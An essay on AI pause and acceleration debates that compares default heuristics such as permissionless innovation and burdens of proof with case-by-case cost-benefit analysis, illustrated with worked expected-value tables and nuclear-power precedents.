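# General defaults and case-by-case cost-benefit analysis in decisions to slow or speed up AI

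## The decisions at issue and the two ways of making them

Decisions to slow or speed up artificial intelligence (AI) are choices about whether, when and on what conditions companies build and sell more capable AI systems. Companies make many of these choices, legislatures make others, and some would need several governments to agree. People who argue about these decisions mostly reason in one of two ways. Some apply a default heuristic, a general rule for a whole class of decisions that spares them a full analysis of each one. Examples are "new technology is usually good" and "do not proceed until somebody has shown it to be safe". Others do a case-by-case cost-benefit analysis, in which they estimate what each option in a particular decision would gain and lose, and compare the results.

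The dispute extends beyond AI, but the stakes people attach to AI make it sharper. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better. They also saw a real risk that its capabilities would outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. Someone who believes both cannot easily say whether a general rule about technology should cover AI.

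### Which decisions, and who makes them

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counts three things as slowing down: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, for instance by cutting its funding; moving effort from riskier lines of work to others; and halting a category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. The main ways to speed AI up are public funding and the removal of rules.

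Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, decide about training, through which a model acquires its abilities, and release, when customers get to use it. A laboratory can halt either without asking anyone. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted both in September 2026. It paused training of its most advanced models, and about a week later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

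These two decisions guard against different dangers. Delaying a release keeps a model away from customers, but it doesn't reduce the risks of developing and testing the model internally, because the company still has the model and still runs it. OpenAI had warned a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that these internal risks grow as models become more capable.

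Legislatures can forbid AI development or encourage it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the clearest American attempt to do the opposite, the House of Representatives passed a bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years, as Herbosch recounts in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, a presidential order set up a task force to bring court challenges against state AI laws that obstruct innovation. Legislatures can also subsidise AI, which speeds it up without changing any rules.

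A common pace requires agreement between companies or between governments, because whoever slows down alone may fall behind. In the most recent proposal, on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman asked laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman had made a similar request to governments in September, telling the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

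These decisions differ greatly in their downsides and in how easily they can be undone. A laboratory can end a two-week pause whenever it chooses. A legal ban binds every company in the country until the legislature repeals it, and a treaty is even harder to undo. Yet someone who reasons only from "let new technology proceed" would oppose all of them for the same reason.

### Two advisers

Suppose a laboratory has a new model ready, and some of its researchers want to delay its release for six months to work on its safety. One adviser tells the board to go ahead with the release because technology has nearly always done more good than harm. Another advises the board to estimate the benefits and harms of this particular delay.

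The adviser who cites the record needs to know only that the model is a new technology and that new technologies have mostly turned out well. The adviser who wants an estimate needs to know the chance of a serious accident if the model is released now, how much six months of work would lower that chance, what customers would lose by waiting, and whether a less careful rival would fill the gap. The history of railways and vaccines does not contain this information, so someone has to find it or guess.

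Optimists and pessimists can use either method. An adviser who tells the board to wait until somebody proves the model safe (roughly the idea behind the precautionary principle) is also applying a general rule instead of estimating the costs and benefits. An adviser who does make the estimate may favour releasing the model tomorrow.

The standard tool for combining such estimates is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When there are only two outcomes, a good one worth *G* and a bad one that costs *L*, and the bad one has probability *p*, the formula is

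expected value = (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

The numbers in this version of the board's decision are invented. A release that goes well is worth 10 units now and 8 units in six months, because customers wait and competitors take some of the business. An accident causes a loss of 100 units whenever it happens. A release today has a 5% chance of an accident. The board does not know how much the safety work would reduce that chance, so the table shows one case in which it helps a lot and one in which it helps little.

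| Option | Chance of accident | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5% | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Delay, and the safety work goes well | 2% | 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 | 5.84 |
| Delay, and the safety work achieves little | 4% | 0.96 × 8 − 0.04 × 100 | 3.68 |

Releasing now has an expected value of 4.5, so the adviser who said that technology pays off is right that releasing this model is better than not releasing it. But the board is choosing between releasing it now and releasing it in six months, so it needs to know whether the expected value of waiting is above or below 4.5. Waiting is better if the safety work brings the chance of an accident below about 3.2%, and the board can't tell from the general record of technology whether it will.

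The estimate has a weakness too, because its result depends entirely on one figure, the chance of an accident after six months of work. The board may have no good way to determine that figure, and a small error in it reverses the recommendation.

### From the pause letter to pacing

Before 2023, even people who feared that AI might kill everyone seldom discussed slowing it down. Grace, writing at the end of 2022, reported that people in her circle had usually first responded to the idea with "of course not" and then avoided the subject. She thought the first guess should instead be a strong "probably", and that people should think for a decent while before dismissing the idea. She was therefore proposing both a different default and the analysis that the old default had discouraged. She had no strong view on whether a slowdown would hold up under that analysis. She objected to a double standard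 in which people greeted the enormous technical difficulty of making AI safe with enthusiasm but took the difficulty of slowing it down as a reason not to try.

The argument became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the research institute he founded, quotes the letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter was not asking for a halt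 to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published by his Future of Life Institute, instead lists political developments, including a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter cannot account for all of these, because the European Union began work on its law well before the letter appeared.

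Later in 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. Everyone who took part thought that AI was dangerous, and they still could not agree on whether a pause would help. Scott Alexander, who described the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, sorted the views into five:

- A simple pause of six months or so, starting now. This was what the open letter had requested, and the organisers could not find one person to argue for it.
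- A "surgical" pause, which the leading laboratories would save for the moment just before AI becomes dangerous and hold for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows.
- A regulatory pause, which would last until governments had an agency able to check new frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks medicines.
- A total stop, which its defenders hoped might buy a few decades.
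- No pause. Nora Belrose expected a pause to push research towards countries and laboratories that care less about safety, and to become harder to enforce as computing hardware got cheaper.

David Manheim, who favoured the regulatory version, came away from the debate thinking that the great majority of the differences were about prediction rather than values. He thought the participants wanted much the same future but disagreed about what a pause would do. If Manheim was right, a rule about technology in general could not have settled the matter, because their forecasts concerned this technology and particular pauses. He also found that opponents had often been attacking something different from what supporters were proposing, which is a good reason to specify which pause one means before arguing about it.

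Alexander then tried some weighing of his own. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He also thought that a world which never got advanced AI had a more than 50% chance of ending up dead or in steep decline over the next hundred years, most likely through engineered diseases. He did not take these numbers as a case for racing ahead, because a short, well-designed pause might lower the first risk a lot while barely changing the second. Both figures are one writer's judgement and nobody should rely on them heavily, but he was right to compare how much a pause would change each risk, rather than just how large the risks are.

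In a July 2026 statement, AI industry employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities on purpose. They did not request a pause. They reasoned that laboratories might soon automate AI research itself, that society might then need more time, and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. They were asking for what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

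In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and called for an actual slowdown. He told CBS News that the speed of AI's growth was a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*), and he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories and noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) was scornful.

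Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared Amodei's worry about commercial races but raised a more searching objection. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Who makes the decision also matters for the cost-benefit calculation, because a laboratory that delays a model bears much of the commercial loss, while the risk of an accident falls on everybody. Two honest people could fill in the table above with the same probabilities and still reach opposite answers if one of them counted only the company's gains and losses.

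The 2023 letter set a threshold and a minimum length in advance, proposing that nothing above GPT-4 be trained for at least six months. The laboratories' proposals of 2026 mostly tie the pace to evidence about safety, and this has led OpenAI to hold two defaults. For AI at roughly today's level, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* favours wide use with minimal extra regulation. For the training of frontier models, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful behaviour). The two defaults are compatible because they apply to different classes of system, but somebody still has to decide which class the next model belongs to and how much evidence is enough.

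Does a good default settle a decision like the board's or Congress's? If not, what does it still contribute? A rule can be true of technology in general and still leave a particular choice open. But the estimates of costs and benefits may be so poor that a board would do better to trust the rule.

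## What a default is and what it would take for one to settle a decision

Someone who says that the default should be to let AI proceed can mean at least five things. They may be predicting how such cases usually turn out, saying who has the burden of proof, or saying what to do when the arguments are evenly balanced. They may also be stating a binding rule, or just treating the present course as the baseline for measuring gains and losses. People often start an argument with one of these meanings and finish it with another. This is a problem because a default can settle a decision by itself in only some of these senses.

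### Five meanings of the word

A prior is an estimate made before looking at the particular case, based on how similar cases have gone. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains how the website BeerAdvocate uses one to rank beers by user ratings. The site counts every beer as if it already had ten average ratings of 3.66 out of 5, then adds the real ones. A beer that nobody has rated therefore scores 3.66. A single five-star rating raises a new beer's score only to about 3.78, while a hundred raise it to about 4.88.

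A prior can settle a choice on its own when nobody knows anything about the specific case. Once there is some evidence about the case, the prior has to be combined with it. The adviser who told the board that technology has nearly always done more good than harm offered only a prior. Priors also depend on a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the average, and GiveWell concedes that people can dispute the choice of class even for charities. It is unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general.

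People often defend a burden of proof by citing a prior, but the two are different. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, trace most modern accounts of presumption to Archbishop Richard Whately, the author of a nineteenth-century rhetoric textbook. Whately insisted that a presumption in favour of a claim means that the claim stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, not that there is "a preponderance of probability in its favour". A court can presume a defendant innocent without estimating that most defendants are innocent, because the presumption means that the prosecution must prove guilt.

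A burden of proof settles a case only if nobody meets it and someone has the authority to declare that nobody has. The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected that ordinary argument has no such authority. Outside a courtroom, he thought, telling your opponents to prove something amounts to asking a favour, and if they refuse, they lose only the chance to convince the audience. Public argument about AI mostly lacks such an authority too. A licensing agency would provide one, because it could turn down a model whenever the developer's evidence fell short.

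Whately also noticed that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces a presumption against change, but can answer it with a presumption against restrictions. A legal pause on AI would be both a change in the law and a new restriction, so both presumptions seem to count against it. But advanced AI would also change a great deal, and anyone who worries more about changes in the world than changes in the law can use the presumption against change against the developers. Whately left the choice between conflicting presumptions to common sense. Godden and Walton fairly complain that this doesn't resolve the hard part, which is how to make that choice.

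A tie-breaker is the weakest kind of default, because it settles a decision only when the options come out equal. The board's table from the previous section shows how this differs from a burden of proof. Suppose the board thinks the safety work is as likely to go well as to achieve little. Delay then has an expected value of 4.76, against 4.5 for releasing now. A tie-breaker in favour of release doesn't apply, because the two values differ. A burden of proof on whoever wants to wait might well block the delay, because the 0.26 gap is small and rests on guesses.

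Both kinds of default need a reason for favoring one side. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work Godden and Walton discuss, argued that presumptions exist for situations where someone has to act even though evidence is missing or conflicting. The need to act doesn't determine which side to favor, so that choice needs a separate justification, which could be epistemic (this answer is more likely), moral (this mistake is less bad) or procedural.

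A binding rule settles a case by itself, because the person applying it may not reconsider the merits of the case. A law against training models above a certain size settles whether a laboratory may train such a model, but not whether the legislature should have passed the law.

Using the status quo as a baseline never settles a decision by itself. If the board counts from immediate release, a delay in which the safety work goes well is a gain of 1.34. Counting from the delay instead makes immediate release a loss of 1.34, so the delay is better by the same amount either way. The baseline only changes how people describe the outcome. If a pause holds up a cancer drug and a patient dies waiting, one person will call this a harm that the pause inflicted and another will call it a benefit that the patient never received, but the outcome is the same. It also isn't clear what the status quo is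 for AI. It could be today's models or today's rate of improvement, and a pause would preserve the models but end the improvement.

### The exchange under Belrose's essay

Nora Belrose began her contribution to the 2023 pause debate by arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want a moratorium on AI research, because governments do not impose pauses on most new technologies. She wrote that nobody should advocate a moratorium unless the benefits would clearly and "significantly outweigh the costs". She added in a footnote that even a pause with more benefits than costs would be a mistake if some other measure did better.

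Belrose also gave specific reasons why a pause would backfire, so she wasn't relying on the burden alone. But where the burden falls matters a lot to anyone who finds her reasons and the opposing ones about equally plausible. Holly Elmore, who supports a pause, commented that Belrose could have stopped after the sentence about the burden, because that was the crux of their disagreement. Another commenter, Yonatan Cale, pointed out that one could just as well start from the observation that people do not usually bring more intelligent life forms to live among them, which would put the burden on the developers.

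The commenter FlorianH objected to Belrose's inference from how often governments pause technologies to who bears the burden of proof. FlorianH argued that one should support a pause exactly when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, including some allowance for risks nobody has identified. On this view, the rarity of pauses proves little, because governments may have been wrong not to pause some earlier technologies, or few earlier technologies may have had a downside large enough to make a pause worth considering. This is a good objection to the argument as Belrose stated it, which needs a further premise, presumably that pauses are rare because they are usually a bad idea.

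Matthew Barnett, who had also written an essay for the debate, agreed with FlorianH in theory but not in practice. He asked readers to imagine that they lead a nation and are deciding whether to censor a radical professor. They are very confident that the professor's views are worthless. An adviser analyses the costs and benefits of censorship in this one case and reports that it would do slightly more social good than harm.

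Barnett's first reaction was that the analysis had probably left something out, such as the chilling effect on other professors whose views might have merit. He then supposed that the adviser had tried to count such indirect effects, and that the leader had checked the work and found no flaw. He still thought the leader should follow the general rule against censoring professors, unless the leader was extremely confident in the method. He would treat a ban on a technology the same way, and override the rule only on strong evidence or after very long examination.

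FlorianH replied that this was a worry about bias. If people who estimate the value of bans tend to overlook certain costs, they should add reasonable placeholders for those costs and widen their uncertainty. They can then compare costs and benefits even-handedly, without requiring the benefits to exceed the costs by any special margin.

### How large the margin should be

To test that reply with invented numbers, suppose that the net benefit of banning a technology has averaged −10 in past cases, with a standard deviation of 5. If the values follow a bell curve, about one ban in 44 does more good than harm. Analysts now study a proposed ban and estimate its net benefit at +2. Their estimate is unbiased, but it has a standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically are from the true value.

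The way to combine the two is to average them and give each a weight equal to one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation or standard error). Dario Amodei, long before he ran Anthropic, worked out the mathematics of this for GiveWell. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and the study produces an estimate *x* with standard error *s*, then

updated mean = (*m*/*t*² + *x*/*s*²) ÷ (1/*t*² + 1/*s*²).

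For a rough study with a standard error of 10, this is (−0.4 + 0.02) ÷ (0.04 + 0.01), or −7.6, so the estimate stays close to the prior. For a careful study with the same headline result but a standard error of 2, it is (−0.4 + 0.5) ÷ (0.04 + 0.25), or about +0.3, and the ban comes out slightly ahead.

| Standard error of the study | Weight on the study | Updated mean after a finding of +2 | Finding needed to bring the mean above zero |
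|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | +1.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 86% | +0.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | −4.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 20% | −7.6 | 40 |

The last column shows the margin that Barnett wanted. It grows with the square of the error, so a study with twice the error has to find a benefit four times as large to override the default. With an error of 10 the default is practically impossible to override, while with an error of 1 almost any positive finding is enough.

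FlorianH was right that after a proper correction one should just compare benefits with costs. Adding a further margin to the updated mean would count the bad record of bans twice. The correction is needed even though the analysts in this example are unbiased, because their estimate is noisy. Widening the uncertainty isn't enough, because a wider interval around +2 is still centered on +2. The extra width changes the decision only if there is a prior, which gets more weight as the study gets less. Similarly, if Barnett's leader fails to find a flaw in the adviser's report, that is some evidence that the report is good, but it doesn't make the standard error small.

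Noise in the estimates matters more when somebody picks the best-looking of several options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the chosen option usually turns out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If ten versions of a pause are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the best-looking version will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average. The same applies to a laboratory that compares ten release plans.

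A fixed margin, which is one way to read Belrose's "significantly", also works badly. Suppose a government requires every proposed ban to show a net benefit of at least 5. It will reject a ban if the study finds +2 with an error of 1, although the updated mean is positive, and accept one if the study finds +6 with an error of 10, although the updated mean is −6.8. GiveWell made the same complaint about donors who sense that an estimate is too optimistic and multiply it by 10% or 20%, because nothing ensures that the discount matches the weakness of the estimate.

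Commenters on GiveWell's post had already made much of the later argument between Barnett and FlorianH. The philosopher Toby Ord thought the post conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. He said, in effect, that people should correct the estimate and then maximise. Amodei answered that this made a fundamental practical problem look like a technicality. He thought expected value might be the right goal, but that explicit calculations of it were usually misleading because they were too hard to do, and that heuristics and intuition tended to be more reliable. He also said that his formula was meant to show why rough estimates mislead, and that using it for an actual computation would be much harder.

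That warning applies to the table above. Nobody has a list of past bans with the net benefit of each, and no study of an AI pause has a trustworthy standard error. So a government that can't calculate the right margin may do better to apply a crude rule demanding strong evidence than to take a rough study literally. This is a good argument for using Barnett's rule as a stopgap, though it gets weaker as the studies improve.

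The prior's average or spread may also be wrong. If the standard deviation among past bans were 20 instead of 5, even the rough study would need to find only 2.5 to bring the mean above zero, so the +2 would almost be enough. David Barry, another commenter on the GiveWell post, calculated how much the spread can matter for charities. He started with a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described the top 5% of charities doing that kind of work. A typical one would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the charities' cost-effectiveness ranged over four orders of magnitude, but only about $260 if it ranged over one.

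The bell curve is also an assumption, and it matters most when somebody claims that the stakes are enormous. GiveWell considered a stranger who threatens to do vast harm unless you hand over some money, a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of size *X* has an error of *X*, the updated value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100, so the more extravagant claim counts for less. Ord replied that a bell curve is the wrong shape for such cases. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, a ban worth +1,000 is almost impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. People who think AI could kill everyone have good reason not to accept a prior whose shape nearly rules out stakes that large.

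### Defaults that better evidence does not remove

If the standard error shrinks to zero, the margin in the example above disappears. But even if Barnett's leader had a perfect forecast showing that censoring the professor would do slightly more good than harm, many people would still refuse to do it. They think the professor has a right to speak, and they don't mean this as a prediction about the consequences. Most readers therefore have two separate reasons for siding with him, his right to speak and the uncertainty of the forecast, so his case is not a clean test of how to treat rough estimates.

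FlorianH tried to remove the second reason with a different case. You are hunting a tiger, and you have a 50% chance of starving if you don't kill it. After a quick look at your gun, you estimate a 51% chance that it will shoot you in the face and a 49% chance that it will kill the tiger. Your chance of survival is 49% if you use the gun and 50% if you don't. Although the difference is tiny and the estimate is rough, it seems sensible to put the gun down, or at least examine it more closely before firing.

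Barnett answered that the hunter has no presumption to overcome, whereas there is a moral and legal presumption against censorship. He thought there was also a presumption against a compulsory pause, because "inventing a new rule and forcing everyone to follow it" requires some justification. He suggested that doubters ask whether they would have had a presumption against pausing bicycles until somebody proved them safe, though he was not claiming that AI is as safe as a bicycle.

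His asymmetry is about coercion, so it applies to a law that forces companies to stop training but not to a laboratory's decision to delay its own model. The laboratory's board is in much the same position as the hunter. If it believes the estimate, it can act on a small advantage without the special justification a legislature would need. The presumption against compulsory pauses therefore lacks its main support when a company is considering a voluntary one.

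The hunter also differs from an AI company in that his gun endangers only him. If it might also hit people in a nearby village, they could reasonably ask him to justify firing it. A company that trains a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. If forcing a rule on everyone needs a justification, forcing a risk on everyone seems to need one too. A faulty bicycle mostly hurts its rider, which may be why the presumption in favour of bicycles is so easy to accept.

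The distinction between action and inaction doesn't clearly favour either side, because the legislature would be acting if it imposed a pause and the company is acting when it trains the model. Someone who puts the burden on the legislature gives more weight to freedom from compulsion than to freedom from danger, and someone who puts it on the company does the reverse. They could agree on every forecast and still disagree about which freedom deserves more weight.

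Legitimacy and accurate forecasts also don't always go together. Godden and Walton describe a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but tends to oversleep. Others are entitled to presume that he will raise it, though they would be unwise to count on it. Similarly, the public may be entitled to presume that a company has tested its model properly. Evidence that companies cut corners doesn't remove that entitlement, but it does make the presumption a poor guide to whether the model is safe. Conversely, a group of laboratories might forecast the effects of a pause very well and still lack the authority an elected legislature has to impose one on a competitor.

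These defaults therefore need different override conditions, meaning the evidence or circumstances that are enough to set them aside. A better study can override a presumption based on the record of past bans. If the presumption is based on a right, people have to decide how much harm would justify overriding it before a study can show whether a particular AI system threatens that much harm.

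## The presumption in favour of letting technology proceed

People who think AI should go ahead by default usually call their policy permissionless innovation. Under it, companies may build and sell a new technology without asking first, and courts and regulators deal with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who did much to popularise the term, describes it in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) as treating innovation as innocent until proven guilty. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to stop a technology. Some of the reasons defenders give for this apply to any technology, while others are forecasts of what would happen if governments tried to restrain AI.

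### How places that blocked a technology fared

The economist Robin Hanson argues from the historical record in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He concedes to people who fear AI that most big changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented in some respect, and that each one probably did carry a risk of huge losses. But opponents often managed to block such changes in some region for a time, and on average this went "quite badly for those regions". Hanson wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad compared with that record before he would resist it.

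Hanson's post doesn't list cases or calculate the average. When a commenter asked which changes opponents had blocked indefinitely, the answer was nuclear energy. "Blocked" is too strong, since 441 reactors operate in 30 countries, but economists have studied the losses that slowing the industry down may have caused, and their estimates are large.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the world ended up with 389 fewer nuclear plants because of the 1986 reactor meltdown at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Construction fell sharply after the accident, mostly in democracies, which had been building the most. The researchers used satellite data to measure how much the air in nearby cities improves when a nuclear plant opens, and a standard index to convert the improvement into years of life. By this measure, each plant not built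 meant the loss of about 816,000 years of life, or roughly 318 million across all of them. Alex Tabarrok, discussing these figures in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), thinks the index is on the high side but still considers it almost certain that Chernobyl killed many more people by preventing plants from being built than through its direct effects.

Makarin and colleagues are more careful. They warn against taking the 318 million figure literally, and they decline to say whether the slowdown was a mistake overall, because they could not put a value on the meltdowns it may have prevented. But they found that the slowdown made existing plants more dangerous, because utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and reactors of that age have more accidents.

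Germany is a clearer case because researchers have estimated both the costs and the benefits. It closed half of its nuclear plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that the phase-out could look worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident would be. The size of the loss is less certain than its existence. Jarvis and colleagues had estimated about $12 billion a year in a 2019 working paper with the same title.

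The evidence on Golden Rice, a rice genetically modified to supply vitamin A, is weaker. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion article, reports an estimate by two agricultural economists that delay had led to the loss of 1,424,000 years of life in India since 2002. Nobody was using the rice at that time, so there were no adopters to compare India with. The figure therefore depends on a forecast of how many people would have eaten the rice.

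These studies make it plausible that restricting a useful technology can kill many people. They can't establish Hanson's average, because economists tend to study a restriction when they already suspect it did harm. The nuclear losses occurred because people burned coal and gas instead, so their size depends on how dirty the alternative was. The slowdown after Chernobyl was also hardly a considered pause, since Makarin and colleagues found that, after the accident, members of Congress who received more money from the fossil fuel industry voted against nuclear power more often.

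A commenter on Overcoming Bias raised a deeper problem with the record. If opponents of a change are right, they usually win, so the change never happens and leaves no visible disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people oppose 100 new technologies, of which 80 would do good and 20 would do harm. The opponents stop 15 of the harmful ones and 8 of the good ones. Of the 77 that go ahead, 72 (about 94%) turn out well. A historian who studied only those 77 would conclude that the opponents were nearly always wrong, even though they were right in 15 of the 23 cases they won.

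Hanson's version of the argument partly avoids this problem because he compares regions. A region that refused a harmful technology would look wise next to neighbours that adopted it. But his comparison leaves out any technology that almost every country refuses, such as human cloning, and nobody knows whether refusing it was a mistake. The commenter still thought the people who fear AI are probably wrong.

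Another commenter noticed that when a region bans a technology, everyone can see what it is missing by looking at the places that adopt it. The region can then change its mind and copy them. If the whole world paused AI, there would be no such places to look at, so a mistaken pause might last longer. On the other hand, some of the harm to a region that blocks a technology comes from falling behind its neighbours, which can't happen if they all stop together. Hanson's record is therefore much more relevant to a country that bans AI on its own than to a worldwide pause.

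### The people a delay would have helped

When a drug kills people, their families can blame the regulator that approved it, but when people die because a drug was delayed, their families usually never learn that it would have saved them. Defenders of permissionless innovation conclude that officials will be too cautious unless something counteracts this. *Counterpoint*, an opinion article on AI policy in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of misoprostol, a stomach ulcer drug that the US Food and Drug Administration was slow to approve in the early 1980s, and attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the delay.

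It makes the same argument about driverless cars, using figures from a model by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. In the model, a regulatory delay of 5% would lead to 15,500 additional deaths, and one of 25% would lead to 112,400. These forecasts depend on the cars being much safer than human drivers. According to the article, they would cut road deaths by up to 90%. If the first driverless cars were worse than human drivers, delaying them would save lives.

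FlorianH makes the obvious reply that analysts who overlook a cost should add it instead of leaning towards approval. This is enough for an honest analyst, but it helps less with an agency whose staff will still be blamed for visible harms but not invisible ones. A legislature might reasonably offset this by giving the agency a bias towards approval.

It is doubtful that AI needs a correction in the same direction. When a delay prevents an accident, the people it saves don't know about it either, so delaying and proceeding both have beneficiaries whom nobody can name. Officials probably neglect whichever group has less money and organisation. The patients who needed misoprostol had little of either. An AI laboratory that wants to release a model has lobbyists and paying customers, while the potential victims of an accident that has never happened have no particular reason to organise.

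### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people become safer mainly by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and correcting it. He thought that a rule against acting until you know the outcome would forbid nearly everything, including experiments that might reduce existing dangers. Thierer applies this argument to AI and expects precautionary rules to restrict some harmless systems and miss harms that nobody anticipated.

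Nuclear power offers some support for this presumption. After Chernobyl, engineers studied every reactor of the same type and corrected the flaws that had contributed to the accident. The slowdown in construction then delayed newer, safer designs. The equivalent in AI would be learning to control a model by working with it. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose argues that research on making AI do what people intend went badly before 2020 because researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study.

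All of this depends on people surviving the error and being able to act on what they have learned. The emergency response and clean-up after Chernobyl involved more than 500,000 people and cost an estimated $68 billion, but engineers could still redesign the reactors. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could correct the next version.

Belrose largely accepts this. She thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) comes from sudden jumps in capabilities that leave people no time to notice a problem and intervene. She also thinks such a jump is unlikely unless a pause causes one. Her case for trial and error therefore depends on a forecast about how AI will develop. Someone who expects a sudden jump even without a pause can accept everything Wildavsky wrote about safety and still want to stop development before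 it happens.

Thierer also allows exceptions. He would reserve the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". If the "or" means that any one of these is enough, a small chance of human extinction qualifies, since extinction is irreversible, but it may not qualify if a harm also has to be probable and immediate. Thierer applies the exception to autonomous weapons but says that the vast majority of AI systems are nothing like a hand grenade. That is surely true, but it isn't evidence about the few most powerful ones.

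He adds that critics have to prove a risk with a cost-benefit analysis, not just hypothesise it. But once a critic produces such an analysis, people have to argue about whether its numbers are right, and the presumption doesn't help them decide.

### Whether an exception for AI would stay narrow

Some people might agree that AI deserves special caution but refuse to say so because they fear what politicians would do with the admission. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz described this position in 2023 without fully accepting it. He wanted to understand why people he admired, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, had responded to warnings about AI with arguments he found bizarrely poor. He guessed that they saw politics as having a single dial of progress, which sets how much permission people need for anything, from building houses to training AI.

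On this view, the best policy might be to encourage all technology except the most dangerous AI, but society can only encourage or restrain technology as a whole. Anyone who asks for the exception therefore helps to restrain all of it. The resulting rules would protect established companies and hold back useful applications while doing little to prevent extinction. A supporter of progress would then have reason to oppose the exception in public, even if it would be a good idea in isolation.

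Mowshowitz illustrated the idea with an argument from the start of the Covid pandemic. Hanson had proposed letting small groups deliberately infect themselves and then isolate. Cowen objected that politics can transmit only very blunt messages, so a proposal like this would in practice encourage governments to let the virus run wild. Mowshowitz thought Cowen was partly right, but recalled that rules about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors became more sensible over time because some people kept arguing about the details.

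Nuclear power is good evidence against the strong form of the theory. American regulators made reactors so difficult and expensive to build that the industry almost stopped growing. Economic growth may have been somewhat slower as a result, but it continued for decades, as did progress in computing and medicine. A society can evidently make an exception for one frightening technology without extending it to others.

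Regulation of nuclear power may still become excessive. US regulators often changed their requirements while a plant was under construction, and companies abandoned 40 American reactors after starting to build them. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Makarin and colleagues contrast this with recent Chinese reactors, which took four to six years and about $2 billion each. Someone who proposes a narrow restriction on the riskiest AI should probably worry less about housing policy and more about what the same regulator will do to ordinary AI products ten years later.

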